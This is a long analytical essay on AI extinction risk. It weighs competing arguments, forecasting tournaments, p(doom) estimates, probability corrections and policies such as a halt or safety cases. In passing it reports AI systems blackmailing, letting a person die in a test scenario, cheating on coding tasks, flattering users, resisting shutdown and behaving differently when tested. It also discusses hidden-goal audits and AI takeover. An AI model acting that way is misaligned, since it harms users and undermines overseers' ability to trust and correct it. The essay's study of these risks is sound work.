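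The rating rests on a long argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. It acknowledges that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it thinks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but they worked only from Anthropic's report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

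The newest model seems better behaved in some ways. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic reports its best result so far on an audit that uses thousands of simulated scenarios, and says the model is much less likely than its recent predecessors to exceed the limits it has been given. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the usual additional safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

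Barnett and colleagues would expect better scores from one model to the next, and a long series of worse scores would have counted against their view. But the overall rating gives little reason to favor either side, because it concerns a model that neither side thinks could kill everyone.

In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, argues that alignment can improve while the danger grows, because capabilities are improving faster. A driver who becomes 10% more careful but doubles his speed is probably less safe than before. Mowshowitz thinks the absence of a disaster so far lowers the estimate of risk only modestly. That is reasonable, but better audit scores are a poor test of his view, because he expects them even if the danger is growing. He would need to say how fast alignment would have to improve to change his mind.

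### Alien or human?

On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares list AI misbehaviour that they think fits their theory of "alien drives". Their examples include blackmail by Claude Opus 4, models that let a person die in an Anthropic scenario, cheating on coding tasks, a period when ChatGPT flattered users excessively, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all this behaviour is "distinctly human", since Hitler was a person and people also flatter, cheat and blackmail.

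They are right about the behaviour, because a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing has been trained on many stories about blackmail. Experiments on narrow training also support them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. In unrelated conversations, it then sometimes praised Nazis or said that AIs should enslave humans. The simplest explanation is that the training pushed it towards a stock villain from human culture. The same idea may explain why permission to cheat works as the remedy for reward hacking, since cheating with permission no longer suggests that the model is playing a villain.

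Yet human programmers don't become Nazis by writing careless code, so the process that led the model to adopt this character isn't human, even if the character is. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect models that imitate people to seem human most of the time, so human-sounding misbehaviour isn't strong evidence against their view.

They rely more on the strange inputs that make models ignore their training, including apparent nonsense that would have no such effect on a person. Barnett and colleagues say these inputs reveal little because there is no reason to think a superintelligence would face inputs selected by an adversary. A defender could answer that a superintelligence would select such inputs itself, by searching for whatever most strongly satisfied its drives. People did something similar when they invented sweets far more intense than any fruit. It is an open question whether an AI's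 drives would lead it to something equally far from what its developers wanted, and experiments with ordinary conversations won't answer it.

Whether AI drives are called human-like also matters less than both sides suggest. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. But people's morals vary widely, and some of the worst people have held great power. A human-like AI might still take control of the world, though it would be less likely to kill everyone, because human tyrants generally want subjects. Evidence that AI drives are human-like therefore counts more against the risk of extinction than against the risk of disempowerment.

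### The record of past predictions

Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate today's language models or predict that it would be easy to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way. When new evidence seemed to contradict Yudkowsky and Soares, the two said their theory had always been compatible with it.

A 2007 essay by Yudkowsky shows how hard this accusation is to settle. In it, he imagines a machine that grants wishes without understanding what people want. A man wishes for it to get his mother out of a burning building, and it blows up the building and throws her clear. Critics say that today's models understand such a request perfectly well, so the difficulty has largely gone away. Yudkowsky says he always expected a clever AI to understand people and doubted only that developers could make it care. Readers can find some support for both interpretations,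 which a precise prediction would have prevented.

It can be honest to revise or clarify a theory after a surprise. By the 1830s, astronomers knew that Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and calculated that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 a German observatory found Neptune within about a degree of the position he gave. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unknown planet, Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist, and the oddity turned out to be evidence for Einstein's theory of general relativity. Both proposals were respectable because astronomers could test them by looking for the planets. Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation for friendly chatbots would be more convincing if it also predicted something that researchers could look for and that critics of the explanation don't expect.

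The wider group of people who worry about AI has a better record of prediction than Barnett and colleagues imply. Omohundro predicted resistance to shutdown 17 years before Palisade's experiment. Bostrom warned in 2014 that an AI might behave well during testing and badly afterwards. Claude Opus 4 showed a mild version of this by behaving differently in apparent tests. In 2016 several researchers, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, described reward hacking as a problem future systems would have.

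Yudkowsky made at least one forecast that can be checked. He gave AI at least a 16% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Paul Christiano gave it 8%. AI succeeded, which shifts the odds between their views by a factor of about two in Yudkowsky's favor. The forecast covered how fast AI would improve, but not what goals it would have.

The successful predictions about behaviour support the premise that training can give AI the wrong goals. Many people who put the risk of extinction at 10% or 20% accept that premise too, and some of the predictions came from them. So these successes are little reason to prefer Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty to those more moderate estimates.

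The optimists' record isn't much better. Barnett and colleagues cite the improvement in OpenAI's models between GPT-1 and GPT-5, but they also did so after the fact. Eight months after their essay appeared, hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on another company. The essay neither ruled out such an attack nor gave readers reason to expect one.

### Results that would separate the views

Both sides can explain most of the existing evidence, so future results will be more useful if people say in advance what they expect. The predictions in this table are inferences from each side's arguments, and neither side has formally committed to them.

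| What researchers could observe | What Yudkowsky and Soares's argument suggests | What Barnett and colleagues' argument suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A repaired model goes through long further training on other tasks | The fault returns, perhaps in a new form | Most of the repair lasts |
| Models get better at recognising tests | They behave increasingly worse outside tests than in them | Developers can keep the difference small |
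| A new generation of models is much more capable | Serious new kinds of misbehaviour appear with little warning | Problems first appear in milder forms that developers can fix |
| Researchers search for hidden goals in more capable models | They fail more often | Their methods keep up |

Researchers have already begun the last kind of test. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth could only talk to the model, without access to its training data or internal workings. Repeating the exercise with each new generation of models would show whether teams could still find the hidden objectives.

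Investigations of real incidents could also help. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether agents tried to deceive people, whether separate agents colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants them to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and establish whether it emerged suddenly. Developers would have something to repair if the misbehaviour grew gradually from a specific fault in training, but a sudden appearance with no identifiable cause would weaken the case that developers can learn from mistakes.

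None of these results would directly test whether an AI that behaves well while it is weak would still behave well once it could defeat humanity. An AI that hid its goals patiently enough might pass every behavioural test. Searching for hidden goals is the most promising way around this problem, since it doesn't depend on the AI choosing to reveal them. But even if researchers can find goals they planted themselves, they might not be able to find one that arose by accident in a much more intelligent system.

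## How likely is it, and how sure must one be before acting?

Governments can't wait for a decisive experiment before deciding what to do about superintelligence, so much of the argument is about probabilities. A person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster is half-jokingly called p(doom), and published estimates range from well under 1% to almost 100%.

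Yudkowsky and Soares give the highest figure, but it is conditional. Hubinger's "more than 10%" covers the next ten years (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*), while Hinton's 10–20% covers about thirty. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander recalled once putting extinction from AI at 33%. Organisers of a 2026 meeting on existential risk asked attendees for their own figures, and 59 agreed to have theirs published. The lowest estimates in the table come from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction.

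| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Extinction, if someone builds superintelligence with current methods | None given | Close to 100% |
| Alexander | Extinction from AI | None given | 33% |
| Attendees at the 2026 meeting | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | By 2100 | 25% (median) |
| Hinton | Extinction from AI | About 30 years | 10–20% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |
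| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

Much of this spread is real disagreement, but some of it comes from people answering different questions. If the yearly risk is constant, Hinton and Hubinger differ more than they seem to, because 15% over thirty years is about 0.5% a year, half of what Hubinger's minimum implies.

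### A tournament about the end of the world

The 2022 tournament ran from June to October and involved 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in various threats to humanity. They gave forecasts and reasons, then revised them over four stages while arguing with teammates. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on the long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast. The reasoning was that people who expect others to think hard will predict them best by thinking hard themselves.

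The medians don't show how widely the AI experts disagreed. A quarter of them put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The superforecasters agreed more closely that the risk was low, and three-quarters of them put it at 1% or less. They gave a higher probability, 2.13%, to an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years.

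The superforecasters' estimates were low partly because they doubted that very capable AI would arrive. In one survey, their median estimate for extinction was 0.225%, but it rose to 1% when they were asked to assume general AI by 2070. That is still far below Yudkowsky and Soares's figure, though theirs assumes superintelligence, which is a stronger condition than general AI.

There are reasons to be cautious about all of these numbers. About 42% of the experts had attended meetings of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some participants complained that teammates had put in little effort, and one recalled a forecaster who predicted that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. When the organisers surveyed members of the public, the median estimate for extinction fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the question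 used different example figures and asked for odds instead of a percentage. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, meant to bring the two groups closer together, did not change either side's views much, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and had little fear of embarrassment because the answers would not be known for a long time. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

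The organisers had some reason to expect this. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) conceded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are badly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

### Eight weeks of trying to agree

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were worried experts. The organisers found the worried experts through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The institute asked both groups how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

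Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried expert spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from persuasion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI.

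Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so they weren't simply misunderstanding each other. They also looked for a question that would be settled by 2030 and whose answer would change both sides' minds. One of the best candidates was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, obtain resources and avoid being switched off. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

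The sceptics and the worried group were much closer on what might happen over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery. Much of their dispute was therefore about speed. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both starting points are defensible, and it's hard to think of an observation before 2030 that would force someone to abandon either.

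### Has either side earned more trust?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on them. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. Across four benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and the experts 24.6%. But they had overestimated progress in green technology. For instance, machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

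Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so nobody can use these scores to decide which group is right about extinction. But the scores weaken the superforecasters' estimate in one respect, because it was based partly on doubts about AI progress.

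The Forecasting Research Institute now asks its forecasters to assume a particular speed of AI progress. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert in mid-2026 gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Neither number is a probability of extinction, but splitting the question this way is an improvement because readers can choose the figure that fits their own view of AI progress.

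### Where would a real number come from?

Narayanan and Kapoor think probability estimates of AI existential risk have no foundation. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they object to governments using such forecasts to restrict what people may do, though not to forecasting as an academic activity. They see only three ways a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic.

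One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates your risk of a car accident from the accident records of drivers like you. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. But none of these cases can show whether superintelligence is possible or whether people could control it.

A forecaster could instead rely on theory. No asteroid has caused human extinction either, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and physicists can calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI, because the unknowns are future inventions and how governments will handle them.

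A forecaster's record on other questions is a weak test of their estimates of very small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart on a broad mix of questions would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score.

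Those numbers are so large because nearly all the questions are about ordinary events, on which the two forecasters agree. If both forecast the same events, all with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand forecasts would usually be enough to tell them apart. But the conclusion still holds, because a thousand correct forecasts about rare floods and bankruptcies wouldn't show much about someone's judgement of superintelligence.

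They also suspect the published figures are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, where they are surrounded by others who agree. Some scoring rules also penalize underestimates more than overestimates, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to give a higher number. They acknowledge that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set these aside because, in their view, whoever wants to restrict freedom has to justify the number.

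Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament and later joined the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that everybody makes claims about the future, including Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider it likely that restricting AI development would increase existential risk. Putting a number on that increase would open the assumption to challenge, whereas words like "likely" or "negligible" can mean very different things to different readers.

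In Hickman's example, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise their estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand. A worried person who had put the extinction risk at 10% and the chance of the attack at 80% would raise theirs only to 10.2%, because the attack would surprise them less.

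The sceptic's figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk if it happens, already gives one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total of one in a million. To be consistent with that total, the sceptic could put the risk after an attack at no more than one in 10,000. This is an embarrassing mistake in an essay that defends using numbers, but it also supports the essay's case, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had just said "very unlikely".

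Hickman is right that stating a probability helps people argue, but that doesn't make the probability reliable. Her best example is the Metaculus forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which climbed from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Those forecasters had a deadline, troop movements to watch and plenty of past invasions for comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor object to forecasting questions that have none of these.

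One of their readers noted that an estimate of the risk normally includes a guess about how well people will respond to it. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% because she expects governments to regulate AI strictly. If a minister cites her 1% as a reason not to regulate, the figure no longer applies.

### Six steps and a small number

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability that each step of his argument would happen by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

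| Step | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that plans and pursues goals | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI without unintended power-seeking than to build a flawed version that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
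| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%. Even his last step doesn't require anyone to die, so his probability of extinction should be lower than his total. Among the reviewers who put their own numbers into the same six steps, Soares got more than 77% and Thorstad got less than one in a million.

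Yudkowsky thinks this kind of calculation tends to give too low a probability, and calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is from August 2015, when the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, the product is 1.6%. Silver put Trump's chances at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

Silver's 50% for the sixth stage was too low, because a Trump who had survived the first five would have been a much stronger candidate than he looked when Silver made the estimate. People who break an event into a list of steps often forget to update in this way. They also hesitate to write down 98% even when a step deserves it, and they overlook ways the event could happen without every step on the list.

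Carlsmith made each step conditional on the earlier ones, so he avoided the crudest version of the mistake. But the worry about moderate numbers still applies to his estimate. Anyone who is unsure about six steps and assigns each a 60% probability will get 4.7%, whatever the steps are about, so his 5% may partly reflect how many steps he chose.

Still, while the fallacy is a reason to distrust a low product, it isn't evidence that the risk is high. Someone who thinks Carlsmith's total is too low has to say which step should be higher, and why. Soares did that, which makes his disagreement with Carlsmith much easier to examine than most disagreements about p(doom).

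### If the argument is wrong

In Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, the starting point is a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The calculation holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means "the argument is sound", then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is flawed.

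A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in top journals. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest dose errors in 1–2% of cases, even though the staff know that lives depend on the arithmetic.

Critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. One physicist spoke of a probability below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The collider was very probably safe, but the chance of human error somewhere in the reasoning was far greater than 10^−40.

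Ord and colleagues were writing about tiny probabilities, but they note that the same correction lowers extremely high ones. Take an argument that extinction is 95% likely if someone builds a superintelligence. Give the argument a 40% chance of being sound, and suppose the risk is 3% if it isn't:

0.95 × 0.4 + 0.03 × 0.6 ≈ 0.40

Now take a sceptic's argument that the risk is only 0.1%. Give it a 90% chance of being sound, with a 20% risk if it fails:

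0.001 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.02

These inputs are invented, but they show how the correction works. The two original estimates differed by a factor of 950, while the corrected ones, 40% and 2%, differ by a factor of about 19. The first person is no longer close to certain, and the second can't call the risk negligible, even though the sceptical argument is probably right.

Ord and colleagues split an argument into its theory, the model that applies the theory to the case at hand, and the calculations. Someone might give a 70% chance that the general theory of how advanced AI pursues goals is adequate, 60% that it fits the systems people will really build, and 95% that the remaining steps contain no mistakes. Multiplying these gives about a 40% chance that the argument is sound. A reader who thinks these estimates are unfair to Yudkowsky and Soares can change any that seem wrong.

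Near certainty about extinction requires great confidence in the argument for it. Suppose the risk of extinction is 95% if the argument is sound and 3% if it isn't. The overall risk then reaches 90% only if the argument has about a 95% chance of being sound. If the argument depends on five premises, each needs to be about 99% likely given the others. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure about what training does to a mind that doesn't exist yet. Independent arguments for the same conclusion would justify more confidence, since they would probably not all fail together, but most arguments for extinction share the premise that training gives AI the wrong goals.

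The formula doesn't overcome Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, though. Most of the sceptic's 2% comes from the 20% risk assumed if the argument fails, and nobody has a method for estimating that risk. If it were 1% instead, the total would drop to about 0.2%. The formula does rule out quoting the result of an argument, high or low, as if the argument couldn't be mistaken.

### From a probability to a decision

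A decision depends on more than the risk. Roughly speaking, a measure is worth taking if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of extinction, *r* is the share of that risk the measure removes, *L* is what people would lose, and *c* is the cost of the measure in the same units. Take the superforecasters' 0.38% and count only the 8.3 billion people now alive. A measure that removed just a hundredth of the risk would save about 315,000 lives on average. One sceptic in the 2023 study said that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

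A government can have good reason to act on a risk it thinks will probably never materialise. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price sets out the principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart patients because missing a real heart attack is much worse than a false alarm.

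Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophe, while its engineers put the real figure nearer one in 100. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI.

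The obvious objection is that any crank could stop any project by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. Price accepts this, but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because leading scientists are raising the alarm and the probabilities they give are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that those probabilities are only guesses, which is why the comparison with Pascal worries them. If someone also counts all the people who might ever be born, even a guess of a very small probability can justify almost any policy.

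Price and his critics place the burden of proof on opposite sides. Price thinks anyone who wants to set the risk aside must meet an exceptionally high standard, since being wrong could kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, much as a criminal court puts it on the prosecutor. Both positions have some merit because they apply to different decisions. Weak evidence can be enough to justify investigating a danger, but a government should need stronger evidence before it bans something.

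The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle contradict themselves, because precautions can also be dangerous. Germany closed nuclear power stations after Fukushima and burned more coal to replace them. One group of economists estimated that the extra air pollution killed roughly 1,100 people a year. Halting AI could also lead to deaths if it delayed new medicines. Precaution may still be right, but deciding that requires comparing the risks on both sides, which takes at least a rough estimate of probability.

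### What a halt would need

MIRI wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. In November 2025, its researchers published a draft international agreement that would require governments to ban the largest training runs and monitor any group of computers more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

We don't need to know how a superintelligence would cause extinction to justify a halt on building one, because a halt would block every route. We don't need to be nearly certain that it would, either. A government that thought a superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone could reasonably refuse to let anyone build one. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't need their strongest claim, that building one would almost certainly kill everyone, to support their policy. Making that claim may even hurt their case when readers assume the policy depends on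 it.

A halt does need good reason to think it would work. If some countries secretly continued AI development, a halt might put the least careful developers in the lead. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to make things worse, but a reader pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident about that either. Timing also matters, though an exact date doesn't. A ban decades too early gives up many years of benefits, and one a month too late is useless.

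Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Vermeer's proposals for better pandemic surveillance and fewer nuclear weapons would qualify. So would requiring companies to report serious AI incidents, which would also help with ordinary accidents. These policies can be justified without a date or probability for extinction, but most of them address hazards that people can already describe. Measures that make sense at negligible risk will also usually be modest, and may fall badly short if the real risk is closer to 40%. The same reader asked why governments shouldn't also check that their policies would be adequate if the risk were high.

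### Making the developer show it

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would ask developers to show that their systems are safe. They would have to produce what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil platforms after *Piper Alpha* exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Since then, operators have had to identify the major hazards themselves and show how they control them, instead of waiting for an inspector to find problems.

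Under such a rule, the developer would have to argue that its AI couldn't or wouldn't kill everyone, and critics of AI companies wouldn't have to describe how it would. This may be fairly easy for a weak system, because testers can show that it lacks the ability to do great harm, even with help. For a stronger one, the developer might argue that monitoring and restricted access would stop it even if it tried. Once a system is too capable for those safeguards to work, the only argument left is that it wouldn't try to do harm, which researchers can't yet reliably check.

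The regulator would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally regards an industrial risk to members of the public as unacceptable if it gives someone more than a one-in-10,000 chance of dying in a year, and as broadly acceptable if the chance is below one in a million. The superforecasters' 0.38%, the lowest estimate in the table, comes to about one in 20,000 a year if spread evenly over the years to 2100. That is about fifty times the broadly acceptable limit, and the Executive's limits were meant for accidents that leave most people alive.

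Safety cases can also go wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who wrote the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. An AI company with billions of dollars at stake in a release would face the same temptation, so somebody independent has to be able to reject its safety case.

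An honest developer would have trouble writing a convincing safety case for a superintelligence, because nobody can list every route to disaster, and good behaviour in a weaker system may not carry over to one that could defeat humanity. A regulator who required such a case would in practice be halting development until researchers knew much more, and wouldn't need to settle on a p(doom) to do so.
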